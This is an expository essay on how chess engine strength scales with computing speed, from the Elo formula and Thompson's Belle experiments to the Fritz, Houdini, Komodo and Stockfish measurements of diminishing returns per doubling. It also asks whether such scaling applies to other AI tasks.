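# Does the Relation Between Computer Speed and Chess Strength Hold for Other AI Tasks?

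## What it means to gain Elo points from a faster computer

A chess program picks its moves by working through possible continuations of the game, and a faster computer makes it stronger by letting it examine more of them in the same time. A common rule of thumb, which writers on computer chess credit to the chess master David Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn, is that a program gains fifty to seventy points on the Elo rating scale each time the computer doubles in speed. Chess federations use the same scale to rank human players. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual reference points: 2200 for a master, 2400 for the title of International Master, 2500 for a grandmaster, and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak in 2014. If the rule of thumb holds, three or four doublings raise a program from master to International Master.

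Forecasters of artificial intelligence took an interest in this relation because it seems to show how much ability increases with computing power. Computers have become faster on a fairly regular schedule for decades, so anyone who knew the relation for a task could estimate future performance from future hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on chess and five other areas for clues about the speed of an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, an online post written for a similar reason, tries to separate the gains from human research from the gains from larger machines. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* compares 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware in chess with a very rough 300 points per doubling of human brain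 size, and raises the possibility that human ways of thinking scale much better than chess algorithms do.

### What a rating point measures

The scale is the work of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player who designed it for the United States Chess Federation. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. In Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, the author calls the midpoint of 2000 and the four-digit numbers entirely arbitrary. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

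E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For d = 50, the power of ten comes to about 0.75, and E = 1/1.75, or 57%. For d = 70 it comes to about 0.67, and E = 1/1.67, or 60%. The official table of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), rests on a slightly different curve but has the same values at this range: .57 for a difference of 47 to 53 points and .60 for 69 to 76.

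So doubling a program's speed gives it a modest edge. It would win a hundred-game match against an otherwise identical program by about 57–43 or 60–40. This edge is also hard to measure, because in a hundred games without draws, chance alone typically shifts the score by about five points in either direction, or about 35 Elo points. Distinguishing a gain of 50 Elo points from one of 70 with any confidence takes more than a thousand games.

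Turned round, the formula defines the rating difference as a logarithm of odds:

d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

Elo derives this from the assumption that odds multiply. If one player has odds of 2 to 1 against a second, and the second has 3 to 1 against a third, the first should have 6 to 1 against the third. Rating points can be added because the logarithms of the odds add. A gain of 50 points multiplies the odds by about 1.33, and a gain of 70 points by about 1.5. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in speed, would add 500 to 700 points and raise the expected score against the original program to about 95% to 98%. The rating can rise by a fixed amount per doubling for a long time, even though the percentage score cannot keep rising by seven or ten points each time.

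Elo could have published the odds instead of their logarithms. He calculates that a novice would then have a rating of 1,000, an expert 316,200 and a world champion 17,780,000. If a computer gained a steady number of Elo points with each doubling of speed, the same game results on this scale would show its rating multiplying by a constant factor each time, which would look like explosive growth. People still dispute whether Elo points are the natural scale for ability.

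### How a chess program looks ahead

The basic method goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The program starts from the position on the board and tries every legal move, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on. This produces a tree in which each position is a node. Each move by one player is a ply, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies. At some depth the program has to stop and apply an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without looking any further. Shannon's sample formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, then subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move.

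The program then works backwards from these estimates. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. If Black always picks the reply worst for White, White's three moves lead to values of +1, −7 and −6, so the program plays the move worth +1.

The difficulty is that the tree grows exponentially with depth, so each extra ply takes a multiple of all the work before it. A typical position offers about thirty legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and every further pair of moves multiplies the total by another thousand. Shannon calculates 10^120 variations for a whole game of forty moves a side.

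Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions a program has to examine. Suppose the program has already found a move worth 3 and, while examining an alternative, finds a reply that limits the alternative to 2 at most. The other replies can't make the alternative better than the first move, so the program skips them.

Pruning works best when the program happens to examine good moves first, and in the best case it reduces the number of nodes to roughly the square root of the full total. The effective branching factor is the factor by which search time grows with each additional ply. According to Regan, with thirty to forty legal moves per position, pruning alone lowers this factor to about 6. Newer programs get it below 2 by searching less promising moves to a reduced depth, at the risk of overlooking something in them.

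### From plies to doublings

Two quantities now determine what a faster computer is worth. Write b for the effective branching factor and g for the gain per ply, meaning the Elo points that a program gains by searching one ply deeper. A search to depth n takes time proportional to b^n. Doubling the speed of the computer therefore buys k extra plies, where

b^k = 2, and so k = 1 / log2(b)

Each extra ply is worth g points, which gives

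gain per doubling = g / log2(b)

Suppose a program has a branching factor of 4 and gains 120 Elo points per ply. Searching one more ply takes four times as long, which is two doublings, so each doubling is worth 60 points. Each doubling adds half a ply on average, because the program searches to depth 1, then 2, then 3, until its time is up, and with twice the time it completes one more round in about half of its positions.

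At the same 120 points per ply, the gain per doubling falls to about 46 points with a branching factor of 6 and rises to 120 with a branching factor of 2. But better pruning does not automatically make hardware more valuable. If a program lowers its branching factor by searching most moves less thoroughly, going one ply deeper no longer means searching a full ply, and the extra ply may add fewer points. The branching factor and the points per ply should therefore be measured in the same program.

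A computer that runs twice as fast does as much work as the old one does in twice the time, so experimenters can double either the speed or the time. Doubling the number of processors is not equivalent, because chess programs have trouble dividing a search among them. Grace reports that, according to folklore on chess-programming forums, doubling a processor's speed adds 60 Elo points and doubling the number of processors adds 40.

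The formula gives logarithmic returns, the same number of points for every doubling of speed, only if g and b stay constant. Exponential growth of the tree makes depth rise with the logarithm of speed, but it does not guarantee that the twelfth ply adds as many points as the sixth. If the gain per ply in the invented program fell from 120 to 80 to 40 points, the gain per doubling would fall from 60 to 40 to 20, and the curve would flatten even though the tree had not changed.

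Regan presents an argument that gives a reason to expect Elo gains from faster computers to flatten eventually. Chess has a highest possible rating, the argument goes, because a strong program can probably force some draws against any opponent, even a perfect one. As a hypothetical example, if a program draws one game in ten against a perfect opponent and loses the rest, its expected score is 5%, and the Elo formula places the perfect opponent about 510 points above it. More search could not earn a higher rating than that against this program. Experiments are needed to determine how close real programs are to such a ceiling.

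### Success rates on the same scale

Most tasks have no opponent. A system attempts a set of problems and solves some share of them. To compare such results with chess, one can treat the set of problems as if it were a player and each solved problem as a win. A success rate p then becomes

log-odds points = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

which is Elo's formula with a success rate in place of the expected score. A rate of 50% comes out at 0 and a rate of 60% at 70, so a system that moves from 50% to 60% when its computation doubles has gained about 70 log-odds points, the top of the range for chess. A move from 90% to 95% is worth about 130 points, because it slightly more than doubles the odds of success, from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1.

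The conversion from success rates to Elo points is exact, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are in the test. Suppose a system solves 50 problems out of 100 and a faster version solves the same 50 plus ten more, a gain of 70 points. If the test also included 100 problems so easy that both versions solved them all, the faster version would still solve only those ten extra problems, but the success rates would be 75% and 80% and the gain would shrink to 50 points. If the 100 added problems were impossible instead, the rates would be 25% and 30%, and the same ten extra problems would give a gain of 44 points.

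The number of points gained also depends on how much the problems in a test vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a slight improvement can take a system from solving almost none to solving almost all, which is worth many hundreds of points. If their difficulty varies widely, the same improvement barely changes the score. Chess ratings are partly protected from this because players face many different opponents and the results have to fit on one scale, a check that a single test lacks. So if chess and another task both gain "about 70 points" per doubling of computer speed, that is weak evidence of a deeper similarity. The shape of the curve across many doublings on one fixed test is more reliable than its height.

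### What it would take for the chess result to generalise

People who say that the chess relation generalises may be making different claims. The weakest is that other tasks show the same shape of curve, with each doubling of computation adding a roughly constant amount. A task that gained 10 log-odds points from each of twenty successive doublings would fit this claim.

A stronger claim is that the gain is about as large as in chess. The same invented task would be a counterexample. The gain could also be similar in size but not in shape. For example, a system might gain 60 points from one doubling of speed and 5 from the next.

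To forecast from the relation between computer speed and chess strength, one also has to know how fast computation will grow and how much progress will come from other sources. Grace finds that chess programs gained about fifty points a year over four decades, with noisy evidence that hardware accounted for about half, so a projection based on hardware alone would have been far too low. Even specialists with experimental results disagreed about how much deeper search would help. Regan recounts that around 1990, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in any foreseeable time, while the builders of the chess machine Deep Thought projected a rating of 3400 from a search of 14 or 15 plies. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and, in Regan's judgement, landed between the two projections.

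Chess also has features that many tasks lack. Shannon chose it partly because the problem is "sharply defined" in both the allowed moves and the goal. It is an example of clean search, in which the options are known, the program can simulate their results exactly, and it can score the outcome automatically. The evaluation function only estimates how good a position is, but checkmate is definite, so a program can test its estimates by playing millions of games against itself. Shannon hoped that chess would open the way to machines that route telephone calls, translate languages and orchestrate melodies. Call routing comes fairly close to clean search. For a melody, a computer can list and play the options, but no rule settles which one is best. And when a result comes only from a laboratory experiment or a customer's reaction, a faster processor does not shorten the wait for it.

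Finally, computation can go into a system at two points. Training compute is what developers use once, to build a model, and inference compute is what the model uses each time it chooses a move or produces an answer. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computation than running it. Older chess programs used almost no training compute because people wrote their evaluation functions by hand, and a faster computer gave them more search per move. The rule of fifty to seventy points is therefore about inference compute. Doubling a language model's training compute is a different kind of doubling, and the arithmetic of game trees gives no reason to expect the same gain from both.

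## Belle and the origin of the fifty-to-seventy estimate

The first attempts to measure how much a faster computer improves chess play compared different programs. Gillogly and Newborn each tried this in 1978, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000). Newborn counted the positions that various programs examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament ratings. He suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points.

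Newborn's comparison attributes the whole difference between programs to hardware, but a team with access to a large computer may also have written a better evaluation function. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, avoided this problem by making one program play against itself.

### Belle against Belle

Thompson's Belle was a chess machine with special circuits for generating and evaluating moves, and for a time it was the world computer chess champion. He played copies of Belle against each other in twenty-game matches, varying only how many plies each copy searched. The copies had the same chess knowledge, so any lead had to come from deeper search or luck.

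In the first experiment, each copy of Belle played the copy that searched one ply deeper, from 3 plies against 4 up to 7 against 8. The four-ply copy beat the three-ply copy 16 to 4, which corresponds to 241 Elo points, and the five-ply copy beat the four-ply copy 14½ to 5½, or 168 Elo points. Heinz gives an average of 246 Elo points per ply for the five matches, with no sign of a decline at greater depth. In the second experiment, Thompson played every depth from 4 to 9 plies against every other, for a total of 300 games. The average gain was 217 Elo points per ply, with a slight hint of smaller gains from 6 plies onwards.

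According to Grace's summary of Levy and Newborn's later account of this work, each ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. Above 2,000, which Belle reached at about seven plies, each ply added less, but their account does not show how fast the gain declined. The best chess programs in 1980 were rated about 2,000, so the gain per ply began to shrink at roughly the level they had already reached.

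To convert plies into doublings of speed, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon assumed an effective branching factor of 5.5, at which searching one more ply requires about two and a half doublings. Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling is then equivalent to about 250 points per ply, almost exactly the result of the first Belle experiment. The result of the second experiment is equivalent to 88 points per doubling. Two quite different methods therefore gave similar answers, at least for programs rated below 2,000.

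In a 2005 interview, Thompson still remembered the figure as 100 points per doubling. He added that the curve had to level off somewhere, but that Belle was on the steep part and he could not tell where the levelling would come. For a higher part of the curve, ratings above 2,500, Robinson (1995) derived about 40 points per doubling from what he called a naive extension of Thompson's results. On that basis, he expected a powerful chess machine to reach a rating near 3,000.

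### What Levy and Newborn estimated

The book that usually gets the credit for the rule of thumb is Levy and Newborn's *How Computers Play Chess* (1991). According to Grace, they estimated on page 192 that a program needs a sixfold increase in speed to search one ply deeper, and they took a ply to be worth about 200 points. A sixfold increase is 2.58 doublings, so

gain per doubling = 200 / log2(6) ≈ 77

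This is a little above the range of fifty to seventy that other writers attribute to them.

The fifty-to-seventy wording is harder to trace. People who cite the book for it also give page 192. In *Elo versus speed*, a post from about 2012 on a chess programming forum, Osterlund wrote that he believed the estimate came from the book, but that he did not own a copy and did not know what data it was based on. Albillo (1997), in *How computers play chess*, reviews the book chapter by chapter and says that the chapter "The Evolution of Computing Systems for Chess Programs" predicts gains from faster hardware, but gives no figures from it. None of these writers quotes the sentence containing the estimate, so whether Levy and Newborn ever gave a range of fifty to seventy points remains unconfirmed.

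Both ends of the range were certainly in circulation by 2000. In that year Gibert (2000), in *How much really does CPU power mean?*, offered other members of an online chess club a formula for comparing two computers:

rating difference = 72 × ln(s1 / s2)

where s1 and s2 are their speeds and the constant 72 corresponds to 50 points per doubling. A week later Kappler (2000), in *Is double the computer speed adds approximately 30 FIDE rating points?*, answered that everything he had seen gave 70. Newborn himself seems to have preferred a higher number. JayRod, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, found him still giving 100 points per doubling on page 257 of his 2011 book *Beyond Deep Blue*.

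One can get from Grace's version of the estimate to the popular one. If searching one ply deeper requires a sixfold increase in speed, then fifty to seventy points per doubling means roughly 130 to 180 points per ply. That would be reasonable for programs rated above 2,000, where Belle's gains had begun to shrink, and Levy and Newborn may have lowered their estimate for this reason. But this is a guess, and Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, gave Osterlund a competing explanation, that the rule rested on a typical branching factor of 4. In that case a ply takes two doublings and the rule implies only 100 to 140 points per ply, well below Thompson's averages. At Thompson's 200 points per ply, a branching factor of 4 would give 100 points per doubling.

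Some programmers used the range without relying on the book. When jack512 asked in *Computer Chess Strength* whether Thompson's 100 points still held, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, replied that doubling the time limit typically gains 50 to 70 points, and that the gain shrinks as the time grows. In a newsgroup thread with Uski and others in the Deep Blue era, John Stanback guessed that a program rated 2,200 at a thousand nodes per second would gain 70 points from one doubling and about 10% less from each doubling after that. Under Stanback's rule, the program could never pass 2,900, because the gains of 70 + 63 + 56.7 and so on add up to 700.

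### The argument from a decade of ratings

Tournament results gave Levy and Newborn a second reason to believe that each additional ply added 200 rating points. Between 1978 and 1989, faster computers let the best programs search several plies deeper, and their ratings rose by about 200 points for each additional ply, which seemed to agree with Thompson's laboratory result.

Grace objects that the agreement holds only if software barely improved over the eleven years. If programmers also improved the evaluation function or the search, some of each 200-point rise came from their work, and the gain from hardware must be smaller. She also points out that for most of that period the best programs were already rated above 2,000, where Thompson's own results predict less than 200 points per ply. The historical rate therefore matches his results for weaker programs, not for programs of that strength.

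Grace compares versions of the chess program Rybka on equivalent hardware to show that software makes a large difference. The version that led the field in 2006 rates about 200 points below a later one. But this comparison comes from a different period, and she notes that nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump, so we cannot use it to estimate how much software contributed in the 1980s. Some programmers at the time thought the contribution was small. The Spracklens, who created the microcomputer program Sargon, attributed 90% of the improvement up to the early 1980s to faster evaluation and only 10% to better evaluation. Even their estimate does not isolate the effect of hardware, because faster evaluation can come from tighter code as well as faster chips.

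A doubling of speed was worth 77 points if hardware accounted for all of the 200 points per ply, and 39 if it accounted for half. The range of fifty to seventy would mean that between about a tenth and a third of the total came from software. Newborn later noticed that the historical ratings rose almost in a straight line with search depth up to a rating of about 2,500, while Thompson's curve bent at 2,000. Improving software would produce this difference, because it would hide a falling return from depth.

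### Why twenty games are too few

Thompson's method removes the problem of software, but his matches were very short. Suppose the deeper copy wins a twenty-game match by 15 points to 5. Its score is 75%, and the Elo formula turns this into a gain of 191 points. To find out how far luck could have moved the result, Heinz uses the standard error of the score,

s = √(w × (1 − w) / n)

where w is the score as a fraction and n is the number of games. Here s is about 0.097, and the usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The copy's true expected score could lie anywhere between 56% and 94%, which means a gain of anything from about 40 to about 480 Elo points. With a thousand games and the same 75% score, the range would narrow to between 167 and 217.

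Pooling all the games gives a better estimate of the average gain, so Thompson had good grounds for thinking that an extra ply added a lot of strength. But testing whether the ninth ply adds less than the fifth requires comparing individual matches, and twenty games were too few to distinguish a constant gain from one that fell by half.

Most later experiments had the same weakness. Berliner and colleagues measured 195 points per ply for their machine Hitech and 232 for Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, in matches of sixteen games. Schaeffer's program Phoenix gained 228 points per ply in matches of twenty games. Junghanns and colleagues played eighty games per match with The Turk and found a gain of about 200 points per ply, and the scores rose from 6 plies onwards. Two teams varied time or speed instead of depth, and both found gains of more than seventy points per doubling. The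 Szabos measured 156 for TechMate, and Mysliwietz measured 109 for Zugzwang over nine successive doublings. Heinz reanalysed these experiments together with Thompson's and concluded that none had enough games to establish the differences in strength with confidence. He estimated that a test for diminishing returns needs at least a thousand games per match.

### Seventeen thousand games with Fritz

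Heinz then ran such a test himself with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. He first played 2,500 games between identical copies at 8 plies to check that the opening book did not favour one colour. White scored 51.4%, close enough to even for his purpose. In the remaining 14,650 games, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other, from 6 plies against 5 up to 12 against 11. The copies played each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game, and both had the same amount of memory.

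The limit applied only to the nominal depth of the search, because Fritz still pruned weak moves and searched critical ones more deeply, as in a normal game. Heinz points out that it is unclear whether some earlier experimenters meant nominal depth or a search of every line to the same length.

Heinz at first played 1,050 games in each of the three deepest matches, but later extended every match to 3,000. *Self-play* (Haworth, 2002) gives the results of the longer series. The last column of the table below leaves out draws and applies the Elo formula to the odds of a win against a loss.

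| Plies | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain per ply | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 against 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 134 | 254 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 115 | 250 |
| 11 against 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 92 | 202 |
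| 12 against 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 84 | 193 |

The gain per ply falls by half between the second match and the last. Even with his shorter series, Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that gains were smaller in the deeper matches than in the shallowest ones. He could not establish the exact shape of the decline. His data were still consistent with a gain that was constant up to 8 plies and then constant at a lower level, although he thought this very unlikely.

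Haworth showed that the evidence was stronger than Heinz had claimed. Heinz had put a margin of error around each match and checked whether the margins overlapped. But the matches were independent, and two independent errors seldom both go the unhelpful way at once. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 1 point each give a combined error of 1.4 points and not 2. Heinz had also treated a draw as if it were half a win and half a loss, which overstates the role of chance, because a match with many draws varies less than one full of wins and losses. If d is the fraction of games drawn, the correct standard error is

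s = √((w × (1 − w) − d/4) / n)

For the match between 12 and 11 plies, where over half the games were draws, this reduces the error by about a third. With both corrections, Haworth was at least 99.8% confident that the deeper copy's advantage declined in every comparison between matches two plies apart. The decline is less certain between neighbouring matches. The confidence that the ninth ply added less than the eighth is only 68%, and the seventh ply may have added more than the sixth. Haworth left open whether this early rise was due to chance or a real effect at shallow depths.

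Converting these results into gains per doubling requires Fritz's branching factor, which neither Heinz nor Haworth gives. The gain would fall from about 85 points per doubling to 42 if the factor were 4, and from 107 to 53 if it were 3. As long as the branching factor stays roughly constant, the gain halves whatever the factor is, and the fifty-to-seventy range applies to at most part of that decline.

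Part of the decline comes from draws. The deeper copy lost about one game in nine at every depth, but as depth increased, it won fewer games and drew more. Excluding draws, the gain falls from 250 points in the first match to 193 in the last, a drop of less than a quarter, while the ordinary Elo gain drops by almost half. In the thread that JayRod started, the programmer H. G. Muller argues that a high draw rate makes Elo a poor measure of the quality of play, because a good enough player can hold a draw against a much better one. The ordinary figure is more suitable for predicting match results, but the moves themselves may keep improving for longer than the ratings suggest.

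Newborn had looked at the moves directly in 1985. He assumed that when a deeper search changes a program's choice of move, the new choice is usually better, and he counted how often Belle's choice changed in 447 positions as it searched down to 11 plies. The results matched Thompson's closely. But when Hyatt and Newborn repeated the count with Crafty in 1997, its choice of move still changed in 15% to 17% of positions at each ply from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a similar steady rate in his own program, DarkThought, down to 16 plies. If every change improved play equally, these programs should have gained the same number of points from each ply. The Fritz matches suggest that the later changes are worth less, at least as measured by games won, though this compares different programs.

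### When the opponent is a copy

All these matches could also exaggerate the value of search depth because they pit a program against itself, and playing more games would not fix this. Two copies of a program share the same evaluation function and therefore the same errors in judging positions. Almost the only difference between them is that one searches a little deeper. Against a different program, differences in chess knowledge also affect the results, and some games will be decided by positions where neither search depth would help.

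Diep's programmer gave an example in reply to Osterlund. One kind of pruning let Diep search two plies deeper, and the version with it beat the version without it. Against other programs, though, the version without the pruning scored much better. He quoted another programmer's term, "incest testing", for testing a program only against its relatives.

Osterlund's own experiment gives an estimate of the size of the effect. He gave three programs, Stockfish, Crafty and Texel, three different amounts of time each and played 416 games between every pair of the nine players. Doubling a program's time was worth an average of 160 points when measured by direct matches between copies, and 140 when measured by how much better the faster copy did against the other two programs. Direct matches gave the larger figure in five of the six doublings. In this data they exaggerate the gain by about one seventh,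 but each result has a margin of error of about 30 points and the games were extremely fast, so the true exaggeration could be different under tournament conditions.

The effect of self-play is too small to account for the spread in the estimates. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, suspected that self-play explained why Thompson's gains were so much larger than those in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, which come from games between many different programs and implied about 35 points per doubling. But Osterlund's two averages imply a reduction of only an eighth, which would lower Belle's 88 to 100 points to between 77 and 88. A likely explanation for most of the gap, based on the Fritz results, is that by 2003 ordinary computers were searching far deeper than Belle had, to depths where each further doubling added less.

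## Modern chess engines: a gain that shrinks with each doubling

After the Fritz matches, other experimenters measured the gain per doubling directly by varying the number of nodes or the thinking time instead of the depth. Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* did this with Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of the early 2010s. In each match, one copy of Houdini examined twice as many nodes per move as the other. The series covers thirteen doublings, from 2,000 nodes per move to 16 million, with about 5,000 games in each of the fastest matches and 1,000 in each of the slowest. The table gives every second match, and its last column leaves out draws.

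| Nodes per move | Draws | Elo gain | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 16% | 303 | 416 |
| 16,000 against 8,000 | 23% | 237 | 357 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 33% | 179 | 305 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 43% | 136 | 268 |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 51% | 115 | 273 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 61% | 79 | 223 |
| 16 million against 8 million | 67% | 68 | 234 |

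The Elo gain falls by more than three quarters. The last result has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is hard to distinguish from the 78 points of the previous match. Errors of that size could not produce the overall decline, however, so Houdini's returns are not logarithmic over this range. The fifty-to-seventy rule fits only the slow end of the series, and the first doubling added more than four times as much.

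Laskos also found a formula that roughly reproduces the whole series:

gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

where N is the number of nodes per move before the doubling. It gives 313 points at 2,000 nodes and 71 at 8 million. By extending a similar curve to slower games, Laskos estimated that a doubling was worth about 70 points with four minutes for 40 moves, 45 points with two hours, and 25 points with a week.

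### The same curve in other engines

Komodo 9.3 shows the same decline when time is varied instead of nodes. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Andreas Strangmüller ran matches of 3,000 games each with it in 2016. The running totals in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* imply that eight successive doublings, starting from ten-second games, added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 points.

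Osterlund's 14,976 games were played at very short time limits, where doubling the time adds more than the fifty-to-seventy rule suggests. The three limits were 6, 12 and 24 seconds for 60 moves. Going from 6 to 12 seconds added 182 points for Stockfish, 178 for Texel and 146 for Crafty. Going from 12 to 24 seconds added less for every program, with gains of 144, 148 and 106 points. Larry Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, replied that each 1% of extra speed is worth about two Elo points at such speeds, but only about one point in games of five minutes or so. A doubling is about seventy successive increases of 1%, so Kaufman's figures correspond to about 140 and 70 points per doubling.

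Hippke, who wrote *Measuring hardware overhang*, later got a much lower figure with Stockfish 8. A copy given 90 seconds came out only 14 points stronger than one given 45. But that match had just 100 games. If 70% were draws, close to Houdini's rate in its slowest match, Haworth's formula gives a margin of about 37 points either way. The true gain could then be anything from a small loss to about 50 points, so the match is decent evidence against 70 points per doubling but hardly any against 50. Hippke's summary of the wider experiment, in a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, agrees better with the results for the other engines. It gives about 300 points per doubling at very low speeds and about 30 after some ten doublings.

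### What flattens the curve

Part of the explanation is that engines have become very selective. They search less promising moves less deeply. They also try skipping their own turn, and if their position is still good enough after the opponent has moved twice in a row, they stop searching that line.

The effect on the branching factor is large. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, reports a single search from the starting position in which Stockfish 17 needed 631,000 nodes to reach depth 20 and 423 million to reach depth 50. Each extra ply therefore multiplied the work by only about 1.24. At that rate, a doubling of speed adds about three plies, compared with 0.4 for Belle. If each ply still added 200 points, every doubling would add more than 600.

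A ply of such a selective search adds far less strength. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine discards over 90% of moves and can therefore miss short checkmates that a plain search would find at a lower depth. Schröder expected the gain per doubling to rise as branching factors fell, and this effect may explain why modern engines gain so much in very fast games. But selective search also lets them reach a high level after very few nodes, which leaves less for later doublings to add. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move, a fraction of a second on a modern computer, to beat an engine rated about 2,830.

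A tournament between nine versions of Stockfish, also in *Useful data*, supports this account. The games lasted only a few seconds, and each version played once with the normal time and once with a 20% handicap. Stockfish 7 gained about 38 points from having the normal time, while Stockfish 15, which is more than 550 points stronger in fast games, gained about 25.

More search also does little to correct errors in the evaluation function. In the thread that Osterlund started, Diep's programmer described how Jonny, which normally ran on a PC, played in the 2011 world championship on a supercomputer with more than 800 processor cores. It searched at least 15 plies deeper than usual, and at 70 points per doubling it should have gained over 600 points. But in one game it castled into trouble and lost. Diep's programmer had once had to correct the same error in Diep's evaluation function. One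 game proves little, and 800 cores add much less strength than an 800-fold increase in speed would, but the example shows a kind of mistake that even 40 plies of search may not reveal.

### How draws compress the ratings

As in the Fritz matches, draws make the improvement look smaller. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly the better engine, but its 58.5% score corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points. If only the 21 decisive games counted, the lead would be 391 points.

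In the Houdini series, draws rise from 16% of games to 67%. If we leave them out, the gain per doubling falls by 44% instead of 78%. Adam Hair measured the same thing for the engine Gaviota and posted the results in JayRod's thread. Between 2,000 and 128,000 nodes per move, Gaviota's gain per doubling fell from 194 points to 124 with draws included, but only from 265 to 245 without them. Draws therefore account for most of the decline in Gaviota, but for less of it in Houdini, whose gain without draws fell from 416 to 268 over the same range.

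Draws can also shrink the gap between different engines. A contributor to *NNUE at LTC* points out that Stockfish 11 led an engine called Ethereal by 253 points in games of about a minute and by 170 in games of about an hour. But longer games do not always narrow the gap. In tests of 40,000 games each, the Stockfish project found that version 9's lead over version 8 grew from 58 to 69 points when the time increased from 10 to 60 seconds, and version 8's lead over version 7 also grew slightly.

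### How far away is perfect play?

In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), Regan takes the argument that draws limit ratings and applies it to real engines, estimating that perfect play would be rated no higher than 3,500 or 3,600. The main assumption is that a champion engine, with a little randomness in its choice of moves, could score at least 10% to 15% against any opponent. The randomness prevents an all-knowing opponent from steering towards positions where the engine is certain to go wrong. Stockfish was then rated 3,226 on the list Regan considered closest to the human scale. A 15% score implies an opponent rated 301 points above Stockfish, and a 10% score implies one rated 382 points above, so the ceiling is between about 3,530 and 3,610.

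Regan also describes this assumption as the engine drawing two or three games in every twenty. That would be a weaker assumption, because a draw is worth only half a point, so the engine would score 5% to 7.5%. The ceiling would then rise to between about 3,660 and 3,740.

In the discussion below Regan's article, Peter Gerdes objected that perfect play might not earn the highest possible rating. A player who never throws away a win or a draw is perfect in the mathematical sense, but another player might earn a higher rating by setting traps that exploit the opponent's weaknesses. Regan answered that the argument does not depend on a definition of perfect play. It would fail if any program scored over 90% against a slightly randomised Stockfish 8.

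Later engines do this in fast games. In the tournament between nine versions, Stockfish 15 finished 468 to 564 points above Stockfish 8, depending on the openings, equivalent to a score of 94% to 96%. Old engines do much better in slow games. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18, from January 2026, 470 points above Stockfish 9 at its fastest time limit but only 268 points above at its slowest, where Stockfish 9 should score about 18%. Regan's assumption therefore looks wrong for games of a few seconds but plausible for long ones.

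The rating of 3,600 itself means little outside Regan's chosen list. In 2017 another list already had the same engines above 3,400, and according to Stockfish's FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 ranked above 4,000 on some lists. The distance from current engines to the ceiling is more informative, and estimates of it vary enormously. If we add up Laskos's formula over all future doublings, the distance still to go is roughly

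18,100 / (ln 2 × ln N) ≈ 26,100 / ln N

or about 1,450 points at 65 million nodes per move. To halve this distance, an engine would have to square its number of nodes, which at that point takes another 26 doublings. With a slightly different curve through the same data, Laskos got a distance of 1,700 points, and about a third of it comes from doublings beyond the hundredth, far outside anything anyone could build.

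In *Doubling of time control*, a forum member called Ajedrecista fitted another type of curve to the Komodo results, one that levels off quickly. It puts the ceiling only about 100 points above Komodo's rating in its slowest games. Both curves fit their measurements reasonably well, so we cannot tell from the measurements where the ceiling is. In 2020 Laskos withdrew the general claims about a limiting rating, saying it depends on the openings, the opponents and how one counts draws. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also argues from draws and puts the ceiling near 4,000, but the argument supports the existence of a ceiling, not that number.

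### Does Stockfish still gain from a faster computer?

Blass (2026) claimed in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, posted on a chess forum in March 2026, that top engines now gain almost nothing from a doubling of speed. Another member replied that one could then halve an engine's time repeatedly without making it weaker. But in the Houdini series, each halving weakened the engine more than the one before, so repeated halving can do great damage even when the first halving has little effect.

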